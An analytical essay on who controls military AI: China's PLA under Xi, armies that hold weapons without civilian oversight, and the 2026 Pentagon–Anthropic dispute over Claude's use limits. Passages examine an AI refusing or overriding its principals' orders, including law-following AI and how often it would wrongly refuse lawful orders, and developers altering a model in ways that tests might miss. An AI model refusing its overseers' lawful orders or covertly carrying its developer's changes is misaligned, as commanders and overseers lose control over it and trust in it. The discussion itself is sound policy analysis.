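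### What the army's purchases suggest

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, the CSET researchers who studied the army's procurement requests, think Chinese leaders want AI partly because they lack confidence in their officers. In their Foreign Affairs article, *China's AI Arsenal*, they write that political and military leaders "do not trust the PLA's chain of command" and fear it could not keep up in a fast-moving war. They add that the army may be tempted to use AI in place of its "weak, inexperienced officer corps".

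The requests support part of this. Besides the one for help with commanders' planning, Probasco and colleagues found some for software to predict how international and domestic events would develop, and one for a system to match intelligence from several sources to a target's location. An army that asks for these tools wants faster and better-informed decisions. But an army that fully trusted its officers might want the same tools, and the United States is buying similar ones for planning and targeting.

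The claim about distrust goes beyond what these requests show. The Foreign Affairs article quotes no request that mentions distrust, and an officer writing a public notice to suppliers would be unlikely to admit that his superiors distrusted him. The researchers also did not count requests by military task, so it is hard to tell how typical their examples are.

Leaders who doubt an officer's competence can give him planning software and leave him in command, but if they doubt his loyalty, they need a system that watches him or sends orders around him. The planning requests fit doubts about competence better. Nouwens (2025) suggests in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that continued corruption at the top could lead China's leaders to seek AI-enabled command to overcome disloyalty. She describes such command as a distant prospect, held back by political risk, unreliable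 systems and a shortage of good data and talent.

Lim reads the newspaper as rejecting the idea that AI could replace commanders, and he doubts that a leader could easily impose it on such an army. But an army can publicly insist that commanders make the decisions and still buy software that leaves them little choice. A colonel who is given one recommended plan and 30 seconds to approve it still has final authority on paper. An analyst would learn more from the contract's technical details than from either source. The analyst would want to know whether the system records each time an officer rejects its advice, and whether those records go to his commander, his commissar or an office in Beijing.

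Lim also worries about false reports from frightened officers. Such reports would make the planning AI a poor substitute for a general, but they would not stop a leader from trying to use it as one.

### The party's AI or Xi's

Nobody outside China appears to know who holds the credentials for the army's AI, so analysts have to infer this from who controls the army, using the following signs as a guide.

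| What to look for | If the party's elite is in control | If Xi is in control | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commission's empty seats | The party soon fills them, partly with people who don't depend on Xi | They stay empty or go to his followers | Still empty after the October meeting |
| The power to retrain the AI | Several bodies share it | Xi's office has it | Not public |
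| Orders while Xi is ill or abroad | Someone else can give or confirm them | The AI waits for Xi | Not public |
| A policy that Xi wants and others oppose | The Politburo sometimes delays or changes it | It goes ahead | No clear public case |

Official language is a poor guide to whether the party controls Xi or he controls it, because officers would hear the same phrases either way. The December rules require loyalty to the party, and Zhang Shengmin's speech in November demanded obedience to the party, the commission and Xi.

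Formal votes are not much better evidence of whether Xi needs his colleagues' consent. The Central Committee and the Politburo approved the expulsions of the two generals, but a leader who can get any vote he wants may still hold one to make his colleagues share the responsibility. An analyst would learn far more from a vote that Xi lost or had to postpone.

Song and Wright's questions about appointments and the security apparatus are more useful here. Xi has removed most of the high command, including men he had promoted, and the only general left beside him made his career by investigating other officers. Culver says that when and how the army fights "pretty much comes down to" Xi. The army's AI, like the army, therefore probably answers to Xi, with the party as its declared principal. An analyst might put the chance of this at around 80 per cent but shouldn't go much higher, because nearly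 all the evidence comes from the same purges and none of it is about AI directly.

Xi's planned trip to the United States in late September would have been a good time to look for more evidence. The only other member of the commission was Zhang Shengmin, who, Lim notes, has never commanded troops in the field. If an intelligence service saw the army's automated systems change their alert level while Xi was away, it could try to find out whether Zhang had ordered the change or had waited for Xi. But a routine trip may produce no such change, and Xi could still send the order to Beijing from his plane.

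The 2027 congress is a clearer test. If the party filled the commission with experienced commanders who have their own standing in the army, and gave the Politburo a real part in choosing them, that would be a reason to move the estimate back towards party control. Filling it with Xi's protégés would make it complete on paper but should hardly change the estimate. If Xi left it at two members for another five years, it would be difficult to argue that the commission still controlled anything.

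If Xi does control the AI, his neighbours lose much of the protection a cautious committee might have given them, and they still face the party's long-term aims, including its claim to Taiwan. That claim doesn't mean Xi intends to attack. Culver thinks war is not Xi's plan and warns that treating it as already decided would make it inevitable. But the claim will outlast Xi, so a foreign government needs to understand both him and the people who might succeed him. If Xi died before anyone filled the empty seats, Zhang Shengmin would be the commission's only member, and the party's other leaders would have to decide quickly whether the army and its machines should obey him.

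## An AI that answers to the military

The Chinese Communist Party claims to command its army, but some armies answer to nobody outside their own ranks. Any AI they used would probably answer in effect to their generals. A neighbour might find this reassuring, because armies have written procedures and officers who can be reached in a crisis. But generals who aren't under civilian control may be more willing to fight now to avoid a worse war later, and an army's plans can be hard to stop once they are under way.

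### Officers who rule, control or operate

Soldiers will handle nearly all military AI, so their presence in a control room is weak evidence of who is in charge. Officers may rule the state, as Argentina's junta did in 1982. They may control a weapon under a civilian government, as Pakistan's army has done with its nuclear arsenal. Or they may only operate the weapon for politicians who can dismiss them, as in India and the United States.

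These arrangements lead to different results when a head of government forbids an attack that the generals want. In a junta, he is usually an officer himself, and his colleagues may replace him. If officers control the AI under a civilian government, he can forbid the attack, but the AI will still obey the officers. If officers only operate the AI, the attack should not happen.

Official statements rarely settle which arrangement a state has. The PLA Daily articles that give commanders the final say over AI would fit all three. The Pentagon's demand to use Claude without restrictions doesn't show that American officers control it, because the defence secretary who pressed the demand is a civilian.

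A better sign is what happens to an officer who calls for war without permission. Sagan (2001), in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, recalls Major General Orvil Anderson, commandant of the US Air Force's Air University. Anderson lost his job after telling a New York Times reporter in September 1950 that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bomb sites within a week if ordered to.

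### Sagan and Waltz on generals

The political scientists Scott Sagan and Kenneth Waltz argued for years about the spread of nuclear weapons. Waltz thought any government would avoid a nuclear war because it would be so obviously ruinous, and that a state with a secure nuclear force didn't need to study its rival's character or leaders. If the same were true of powerful AI, it would hardly matter whom the AI answered to. Sagan replied in his chapter *More Will Be Worse* that military organisations handle the weapons, and that their habits can lead to wars that don't serve the state's interests.

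He worried especially about preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival now because it expects the rival to be stronger later. He gave five reasons why officers tend to favour it more than civilians do. The profession attracts people who expect war sooner or later, and its training strengthens that belief. Officers learn to define victory as defeating the enemy, without counting the diplomatic, moral and political costs. They like offensives, which let an army carry out its own plan and force the enemy to improvise. They plan one step at a time, so they think little about the world after the war. And they regard managing that world as the politicians' job.

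Sagan also argues that armies depend on fixed routines. A large organisation can't work out every decision from scratch, so it writes standard procedures and often takes the first adequate option instead of looking for the best. It may also come to care more about a number it measures than the purpose behind it. An army that trained an AI on its own plans could pass on these habits. If it scored the AI by targets destroyed, for example, the AI might keep proposing targets after the war had achieved its aim.

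Sagan treats the United States as a hard test of his theory, because civilians there control the military firmly. The Truman administration considered a preventive war against the Soviet Union and rejected it in April 1950, but senior officers kept recommending one. A few years later General Nathan Twining, the Air Force chief of staff, wanted to attack before the Soviet Union had a larger nuclear force. President Eisenhower refused. He doubted that war was inevitable, and thought even a successful nuclear strike would lead to a long conventional war and leave America with a dictatorial government.

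Waltz denied that officers are keener than civilians to use force in a crisis. People who share his view usually argue that soldiers know what combat is like and would have to fight the war themselves. Sagan accepts that Waltz may be right about military interventions in general, but not about preventive war. The American cases support Sagan only up to a point, because Twining could recommend an attack knowing that the president would decide and take the blame. He might have been more careful if the choice had been his alone.

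With AI, generals could face the same choice between war now and war later. A state with a lead in military AI might see a brief chance to strike before its rival caught up, while a state that was behind might want to destroy the leading state's datacentres. If Sagan is right, generals would be more likely than politicians to attack in either case.

### What the statistics show

Sechser (2004), in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?*, ran the first quantitative test of the belief that officers are more cautious than civilian leaders. He found that states under military government were significantly more likely to start militarised conflicts. His explanation is compatible with Waltz's view of American officers, who may be cautious because civilians can punish them for a failed military venture, and who might lose that caution without civilian oversight.

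The generals' combat experience may matter too. A study by Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam of more than 2,500 leaders found that those who had served in the military but never fought were the most likely to start armed conflicts. An analyst assessing an AI controlled by the army should therefore find out which of the generals have been in combat.

The political scientist Nam Kyu Kim offers a different explanation for the record of military regimes. A state with a disputed border builds a large army and gives its generals more money and independence, which makes it easier for them to seize power. The same border also leads to military disputes. In his data, juntas were two to three times as likely to emerge in countries with a territorial rival as in countries with no rival.

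Kim then compared how often different regimes started disputes between 1946 and 2000. The table converts his results into odds, with a democracy's odds set at 1.

| Regime | Ignoring rivalries | Allowing for territorial rivalries | Allowing for all rivalries and lasting differences between pairs of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junta | 1.80 | 1.70 | 1.17 |
| Party regime | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.50 |
| Military strongman | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.21 |
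| Civilian boss | 2.54 | 2.74 | 3.19 |

When Kim did not account for rivalries, juntas started more disputes than party regimes. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would appear by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. Once he accounted for territorial rivalries, that probability rose to 19 per cent, too high to rule out chance, though juntas still started more disputes than democracies. In the last column, party regimes started more disputes than juntas, but that difference could also be due to chance. Regimes led by a civilian boss started the most disputes in every version.

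Another of Kim's tests supports his explanation. Juntas started more territorial disputes than party regimes did, but not more disputes over other issues. If officers were simply more aggressive, we would expect juntas to have started more of both.

Still, Kim's results don't prove that juntas and party regimes are equally dangerous. Juntas' estimated odds of starting a dispute were nearly half again as high as party regimes' before he allowed for territorial rivalries, and about a quarter higher afterwards. One of his two measures of rivalry counts states as rivals if they have had at least three disputes over the same issues, so it partly measures the behaviour he wants to explain. He also concedes that generals may start territorial rivalries to strengthen their own position. If they do, allowing for those rivalries hides some of the harm military rule causes.

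Simple counts of wars are less useful because they ignore how long each type of regime was in power. Mukhametov, in *The Initiation of Interstate Armed Conflicts and Military Rule*, examines 38 wars between states from 1946 to 2007 and finds that military regimes started 16 per cent of them and party regimes 29 per cent. But there were fewer years of military rule. If we use Weisiger's count of the years under each type, which is based on a different classification, juntas would have started about one war in every 49 years of rule and party regimes one in every 57.

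If the border is to blame, settling it would help a neighbour more than restoring civilian control would. If military rule is to blame, generals who controlled an AI would be dangerous even on a peaceful border. Kim's argument also suggests that armies are more likely to control AI where governments fear for their territory. Those governments tend to let generals choose their own staff and equipment, which could include the people and companies that train the AI.

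### Who may act when communications fail

An army that controls an AI still has to decide how much freedom to give its local commanders. Peter Feaver, another political scientist, distinguishes assertive from delegative control of nuclear weapons. Assertive control requires local forces to get permission from the centre for each use, and locks or codes may enforce the rule. Delegative control lets commanders use the weapons on their own judgement, usually within limits the centre has set in advance.

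Tertrais explains in his collection with Sokolski that weapons are more likely to survive an attack if an army spreads them out, moves them around and lets commanders fire them, but safer from theft and misuse if it keeps them together and holds the codes centrally.

Democracies have used delegative control too, so delegation is not a sign that the military controls a state's weapons. In the 1950s, the United States and Britain authorised some nuclear use in advance. In 1960, a committee of the US Congress found that only one 18-year-old with a carbine protected some American nuclear weapons in Europe, and the government began fitting electronic locks. As of 2013, British submarine commanders could still launch their missiles without outside input.

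With AI, the centre can delegate to a machine as well as to an officer.

| | Assertive control | Delegation to an officer | Delegation to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may authorise an attack | Headquarters, each time | The local commander | The AI, under rules set earlier |
| If communications fail | The drones wait or return to base | The commander decides | The AI follows its rules |
| Main danger for a neighbour | It may be tempted to strike the headquarters first | A frightened or ambitious officer may attack | One false signal may set off many units |

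Suppose that a cable fault cuts 40 bases off from headquarters during a crisis. At each base there is a 1 per cent chance that whoever is in charge mistakes the silence for the start of a war and attacks. If 40 officers decide independently, the chance that at least one attacks is about 33 per cent (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). If copies of one AI decide, with the same data and the same flaw, the chance of any attack is only 1 per cent, but all 40 bases would attack together. A neighbour might treat an attack from one base as a mistake, but would be unlikely to see attacks from all 40 that way.

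Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects the choice to depend heavily on fear. Faster wars could leave leaders too little time to decide, which would encourage them to delegate in advance. States that trust their nuclear forces to survive a first strike can wait, but vulnerable ones such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted by automation. Horowitz also points out that armies want weapons that work and that they fully control, so many generals will be reluctant to entrust an attack to an unproven machine.

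### Pakistan's nuclear command

For decades, India has had to assess a nuclear arsenal held by Pakistan's army. Sagan wrote in 2001 that the army controlled the weapons completely and that civilian leaders had only marginal influence, even when they ran the government. Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto seems not to have received full details of the programme before she visited Washington in June 1989. She said that the army didn't consult her before ordering the assembly of Pakistan's first nuclear weapon during a crisis over Kashmir in 1990.

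Later rules gave the prime minister a larger formal role, and by 2013 the prime minister chaired the National Command Authority, the body responsible for the weapons. But according to Tertrais, few doubted that the military would have the final say, especially since its leaders sat on the committee that dealt with using the weapons. In November 2025, a constitutional amendment made the army chief the head of all the armed forces and reserved command of the nuclear forces for an army officer. The amendment brought formal authority over the weapons closer to the military's actual authority.

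A Pakistani prime minister's promises give India limited reassurance. In February 1999, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif signed a declaration with his Indian counterpart, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, on reducing the risk of nuclear war. In May, Indian intelligence found what appeared to be Pakistani regular troops in the mountains near Kargil, on India's side of the line dividing Kashmir. Sharif later said the army had not told him its plans. Its chief, General Pervez Musharraf, denied this. After nearly two months of fighting, Sharif flew to Washington and promised to withdraw the troops. The troops left, so his promise had some value, but the army overthrew him that October.

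India can rely a little more on arrangements that Pakistan's army itself accepts. The two countries have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, including after the Kargil war, under an agreement not to attack those sites. Their directors of military operations can also speak on a hotline. These arrangements show that the army can keep a rule for many years when doing so is easy. They are weaker evidence of what it would do if it were losing a war.

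Pakistan's army has never used a nuclear weapon, which supports Waltz and offers India some further comfort, but the record is short. Even if the chance of use had been 2 per cent a year since Pakistan's 1998 tests, there would have been a 57 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without any use (0.98²⁸). Sokolski also mentions the risk that a faction of the army might seize some of the weapons, which India could not address through a hotline to the army's chief.

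Pakistan has had to assess India's army too. In late 1986, India began an exercise called Brasstacks near the border, with an estimated 250,000 troops and 1,500 tanks. Pakistan feared an invasion and put its forces on alert. Many scholars treat the crisis as a misunderstanding, but Sagan argues that India's army chief, General Krishnaswami Sundarji, designed the exercise to provoke a response that would justify destroying Pakistan's nuclear programme.

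His evidence includes the account of one of Sundarji's senior associates and a memoir by Lieutenant General P. N. Hoon, who commanded India's western forces. Hoon wrote that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi did not know about the plans for war. Both accounts appeared in 2000, long after the events, and people can use memoirs to settle old scores, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. In January 1987, Gandhi himself considered attacking first, and Sundarji argued for a strike that would have included the nuclear sites. A defence ministry adviser argued that there was too much to lose, and his view prevailed.

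So civilian control may have prevented a war without preventing the crisis. An officer who only operates an AI could cause a similar crisis. He could schedule a huge drone exercise near a border, or train the planning system to treat the other side's precautions as preparations for an attack. Politicians would then face a real emergency and an AI that recommended striking first.

### What a neighbour gains and loses

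An army gives a neighbouring state some continuity, because it stays in place when presidents and prime ministers fall, and its plans and procedures outlast the general who commands it. This advantage is smaller when the army rules the country. Juntas usually last only three to five years, according to a figure Mukhametov cites. Sagan argues that armies busy with politics become less competent at their main job. Officers watching one another for signs of a coup may also neglect the dull work of testing software.

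Procedures make an army easier to predict, but they can also leave a government with a single plan. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted to send Germany's army east against Russia instead of west against France. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. An AI could redraw the railway timetable overnight, so generals would have less excuse for refusing to change the plan. But an AI trained only on the army's existing plan might always present that plan as the best option.

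Direct contact with the generals can be valuable too. Milley could tell his Chinese counterpart only that he knew of no American plan to attack, whereas a general who controlled the AI could promise to ground the drones and then do it. But a hotline is only useful if the officer at the other end wants to calm things down. During Brasstacks, the Indian military did not use the hotline to explain its operations, although Pakistan had asked for information.

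To make such contacts more reliable, Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. It would give states a forum to share where they deploy these systems, which could stop an accident from escalating. Officers might accept this more readily than inspections of the AI itself, and a neighbouring state could judge the agreement by whether it received notice before drones arrived.

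The greatest loss for a neighbour is that nobody outside the army can reliably veto the army's plans. Eisenhower refused Twining, and Gandhi's adviser argued successfully against Sundarji, but an army that holds the AI's credentials can ignore both a leader's refusal and an adviser's argument. Foreigners can do little about this. Sagan wants the United States to encourage civilian control in new nuclear states, but he expects such efforts to work best "where they are least needed". A neighbour may do better to negotiate with the prime minister and the army chief together, and get both to sign.

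## An AI that answers to constitutional institutions

Where elected civilians control the generals, a military AI might answer to a constitution instead of to one person or group. People would still give the orders in the constitution's name, so a foreign state needs to know who those people are and what could stop them. A constitutional state will usually give its neighbours more warning of an attack than a personal ruler would, but the attack may still be lawful. The United States is the best current example, because in 2026 its government and one of its AI companies fought openly over who controls a military AI. The president probably controls the use of such an AI in an attack abroad.

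### Three ways to obey a constitution

Suppose an elected president wants drones to destroy a missile factory in a neighbouring country. The constitution lets him repel an attack on his own authority, but he needs the legislature's consent to start a war. His lawyers advise that he doesn't need it here because the factory is about to supply an attack.

Engineers could build the AI to obey officeholders within their lawful powers. If the president ordered a strike, the AI would check that the order came from him and that he has the power to order strikes. It would then accept his lawyers' opinion that the strike was legal, and attack. Armies already work in much the same way, since officers normally presume that an order is lawful unless it plainly isn't.

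The engineers could instead make the AI wait until several branches of government agree, for example by giving the president and the legislature one key each. A strike would then need a vote in the legislature. But a country under missile attack can't wait for a debate, so this AI would need an exception for emergencies, and a president could claim an emergency that didn't exist. If the president's party controlled the legislature, the legislature's consent might be a formality.

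Or the AI could interpret the law for itself. It might decide that the lawyers had stretched the meaning of "attack", and refuse. That could prevent an illegal war that every frightened official had approved. But it would also give the people who trained the AI a good deal of power over what the constitution means.

| Situation | AI obeys officeholders within their powers | AI needs the president and the legislature | AI interprets the law itself |
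|---|---|---|---|
| The president orders the strike on his lawyers' advice | Attacks | Waits for a vote | Depends on its reading of the law |
| The legislature votes for the strike | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks, unless it also applies international law |
| The president sends drones to surround the legislature | Refuses, if it recognises that he has no such power | Refuses | Refuses |
| The neighbour attacks first | Defends the country on his order | Defends it only if there is an emergency exception | Defends the country |

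The country's own citizens have most to gain in the row where the president turns on the legislature, because all three systems offer some protection against a self-coup. The neighbour should pay most attention to the row where the legislature votes for the strike, because all three systems would then probably attack.

### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), is the fullest proposal for an AI that judges legality for itself. They want AI agents in high-stakes work, such as government, to serve their principals loyally but refuse to break the law for them. A human accountant who falsifies the books on her employer's orders is still responsible. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an evaluation of the proposal, quotes their argument that the law on agents has always assumed that agents have an independent duty to obey the law. O'Keefe and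 colleagues call an AI without this duty an "AI henchman", and think a government staffed mostly by henchmen would be much more prone to tyranny. They are most concerned about government work because legal immunities often prevent people from suing officials and the state afterwards.

Much of the earlier legal writing assumed that programmers would have to translate a few rules into code. That might work for a speed limit, but it would probably not work for a phrase such as "unreasonable search". O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI can now reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability. They expect future agents to find the relevant statutes and cases, follow changes in the law, and consult lawyers when a case is hard. In a shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that governments should verify that an agent obeys the law before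 giving it official power.

Consulting a lawyer only helps if the lawyer is independent. If an AI asks the president's own lawyers about the missile factory, it will get the president's answer. It could wait for a court instead, but that may take months.

Even a small error rate could also make the AI hard for commanders to work with. Suppose it checks 1,000 orders a day, 990 lawful and 10 unlawful, and misjudges 2 per cent of each. It would refuse nearly all the unlawful orders but also about 20 lawful ones, so about two-thirds of its refusals would be mistakes. Commanders would soon want a way to override it, and the AI would then in effect answer to whoever held the override.

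The law may also have gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful when an AI does them at superhuman speed or on a huge scale. For example, a police officer may watch a public street, but an AI could watch every street and identify everyone on it. If no statute forbids this, a law-following AI might do it. This gap became one of the main issues between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

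### The developers' rules on seizing power

Some developers already publish rules that go beyond obeying the law. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company released in January 2026 and uses in training, forbids Claude to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. Past power grabs needed soldiers and officials, who might have refused to help, and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse in the same way. To decide if power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it, and whether the attempt is open or secret.

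OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, is less specific about coups. The 2025 version says that humanity should control how AI is used, and rules out using the models to conduct mass surveillance or erode participation in civic life.

These rules could make a self-coup harder, but they offer a foreign state little protection. An elected government that openly bombs a neighbour after a vote in the legislature would pass all of Anthropic's tests. The constitution covers Anthropic's general models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The American military used a separate version, Claude Gov, so a foreign analyst could not safely assume that it would refuse the same requests as the general models.

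### Lawful wars and reluctant courts

In October 2002, the US Congress authorised the use of force against Iraq, and the invasion began in March 2003. An AI that needed approval from both the president and Congress would have taken part. Many governments thought the invasion broke international law, but an AI built to obey domestic institutions might not have treated that as a reason to stop.

American courts rarely rule on whether a war is legal. In 1999, members of Congress sued President Bill Clinton over the 78-day bombing of Yugoslavia, arguing that he needed their permission. Federal courts dismissed the case without deciding whether the bombing was lawful. If engineers built an AI to obey the courts on questions of war, they would have to decide what it should do when no court would rule. If it treated the lack of a ruling as permission, the decision would remain with the president.

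Judges may hesitate to interfere even in how an army buys its software. In April 2026, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend one of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed the company's financial losses against judicial interference in the supply of AI "during an active military conflict". A foreign government has little reason to expect the same judges to be more willing to interfere in a decision to bomb it.

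### What a neighbour can still gain

Democracies started fewer disputes than most dictatorships in Weeks's data, and some of the likely reasons would still apply if states had obedient AI. One is that getting consent takes time. Iraq had five months' notice between the vote in Congress and the invasion. This didn't save Saddam Hussein, but another government might have used the time to find allies or make a deal. Adversaries lose this warning if the president can always skip the vote by calling an attack an emergency.

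Public argument also gives foreigners information. Anthropic's lawsuits put details on the record that most states would keep secret, including who tests the Pentagon's models and who can read what soldiers type into them. The Clearinghouse's docket lists briefs supporting the company from former service secretaries, retired senior officers, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. An intelligence service studying China's military AI would highly value anything similar. But foreigners may mistake one loud faction for the government.

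An election can change who is in charge while the institution stays in control. The AI's credentials can pass with the office, as in a party regime, but with elections everyone knows the date in advance. Handovers can still be tense, as General Milley's calls to his Chinese counterpart showed, but they don't usually leave several claimants each holding a copy of the AI.

Frequent changes of government make both plans and promises less durable. Suppose that a plan to attack a neighbour would take 12 years to prepare, and that each of three elections in that time has a 40 per cent chance of producing a government that drops it. The plan would have a 0.6³, or about 22 per cent, chance of surviving all three. But a president's promise not to attack would have the same chance of lasting if new governments dropped promises just as readily. A neighbour should therefore try to get such promises into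 a treaty or a statute, which a new president can't cancel as easily as a promise made in a speech.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In its August 2026 order, the most detailed account of the dispute, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's terms for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, didn't treat these terms as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

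That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

A military operation worsened the dispute. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software supplier. The district court couldn't tell from the record whether the executive's concern was technical, legal or moral, but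 found it undisputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company had no objection.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If he refused, the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The department was thus threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

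At 3:47 pm the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, emailed him that they were "very close" to a deal.

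Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures on 26 March, five months before she found retaliation. The appeals court in Washington found instead that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The two rulings can stand together because the law at issue in San Francisco concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers manipulation by "any person".

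So Lin's permanent injunction remained in force against the broader measures, but the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the department wasn't using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The full appeals court had not yet said whether it would rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

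### Elected officials or the company

The government's main argument is about democratic control. Americans can vote out a president, and Congress can ban any military use of AI, but neither can dismiss Amodei. If a company may forbid uses that Congress has left legal, its directors in effect make military policy for everyone else. Hegseth said that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". A country whose neighbour has powerful generals would probably welcome the same principle there. The principle would also constrain a company with worse values than Anthropic's, whose owners might want to stop a president from defending an ally.

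The government also makes the practical argument that soldiers need to know before a battle what their equipment will do. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the department call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. Government lawyers argued that the company could also alter a future model in advance to reflect its own moral and political views. The department tests new models before using them, but Lamerton and Roger's audits give it some reason to worry that such tests would miss a change. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

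Anthropic replied that it had never asked to run the military. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had not objected to particular operations. In his view, the two limits reflected what Claude could safely do. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human supervision, where a mistake could be disastrous, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans.

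The company also argued that the government had gone far beyond choosing another supplier. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department replace Claude. Judge Lin's order confirms that the department was free to replace it, and notes that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. Those talks were odd if the government really feared sabotage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's October request for a rehearing, in which Anthropic argued that the appeals court had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad intent.

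The two sides also disagree about the facts. Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic's terms bar weapons development, but RedState, which otherwise presents the ruling as a win for the government, reports that the company has allowed it.

Both sides accept that elected officials should command the armed forces. They disagree most about who should decide what is allowed when AI makes possible something lawmakers never anticipated. The government's position is strongest if Congress can pass new laws quickly. If Congress is deadlocked and the president's lawyers decide what is legal, an unelected supplier's refusal may be one of the few remaining checks.

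Under a contract for "all lawful uses", the department's own lawyers would mostly decide what was lawful, and the model would be expected to comply. This differs from law-following AI, in which O'Keefe and his co-authors want the model to be able to refuse. It could be hard to persuade the Pentagon to accept such a model after September's ruling. RedState reports that the majority treated training Claude to refuse certain uses as deliberate manipulation, even though the judges accepted that the company's intentions were noble. By that reasoning, the department might also exclude a model that refused orders it judged illegal, though no court has decided such a case.

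### How China described the dispute

On 11 March, two days after Anthropic sued, a reporter asked China's defence ministry about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and mentioned the American military's use of AI against Venezuela and Iran. In the ministry's *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*, the spokesman Jiang Bin replied that unrestricted military AI could weaken ethics and accountability in war and lead to a loss of control over the technology. He objected to giving AI too much influence over decisions about war, and to giving algorithms power over life and death. He warned that the future in the film *The Terminator*, in which machines fight humans, could come true.

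Some of this is a reasonable threat assessment. The Pentagon had made the demand, and American forces had used Claude to help choose targets in Iran. The ministry's version left out the word "lawful", which matters a great deal in an American courtroom but would matter much less in Beijing, because a use can be lawful under American law and still be an attack on China.

Other parts of the ministry's criticism look more like propaganda. China's army has been seeking its own system for controlling large groups of aircraft, so the criticism doesn't show that China will do without such weapons. The ministry also didn't name Anthropic or mention the company's other limit, on mass surveillance, perhaps because that subject would have been awkward for the Chinese government.

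Different audiences also got different versions. The ministry's English text says that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, but the Chinese text does not. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) opens with that promise and leaves out the film, while the Pakistani newspaper Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* (2026) mentions the film in its headline. A translator may simply have added the sentence about human control, but an analyst who wants to hold China to it needs to know that it isn't in the original.

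None of the versions addresses whether American AI answers to the president, Congress or a company. The ministry would probably have made the same complaint in any of these cases, so the statement is weak evidence of who Beijing thinks is in control. Changes in how China's forces prepare for an American attack would be better evidence.

### Which principal a foreign analyst would infer

An outsider can use the San Francisco court's findings to fill in the six points of control for Claude Gov as they stood before the February order.

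| Point of control | Who held it |
|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic |
| Custody | The department, its contractors and cloud companies |
| Instructions | Military users, under terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce |
| Logs | The department, since Anthropic couldn't see what users typed |
| Shutdown and retraining | The department could remove the model, but only Anthropic could train a new Claude, which the department then tested |
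| Replacement | The president, who can dismiss the defence secretary, while the department can change suppliers |

Before delivery, Anthropic had real influence over how Claude behaved, but it had almost none afterwards. The president could remove the official in charge, and that official could remove Anthropic. When Anthropic and the president's side disagreed about military use, the president's side got its way.

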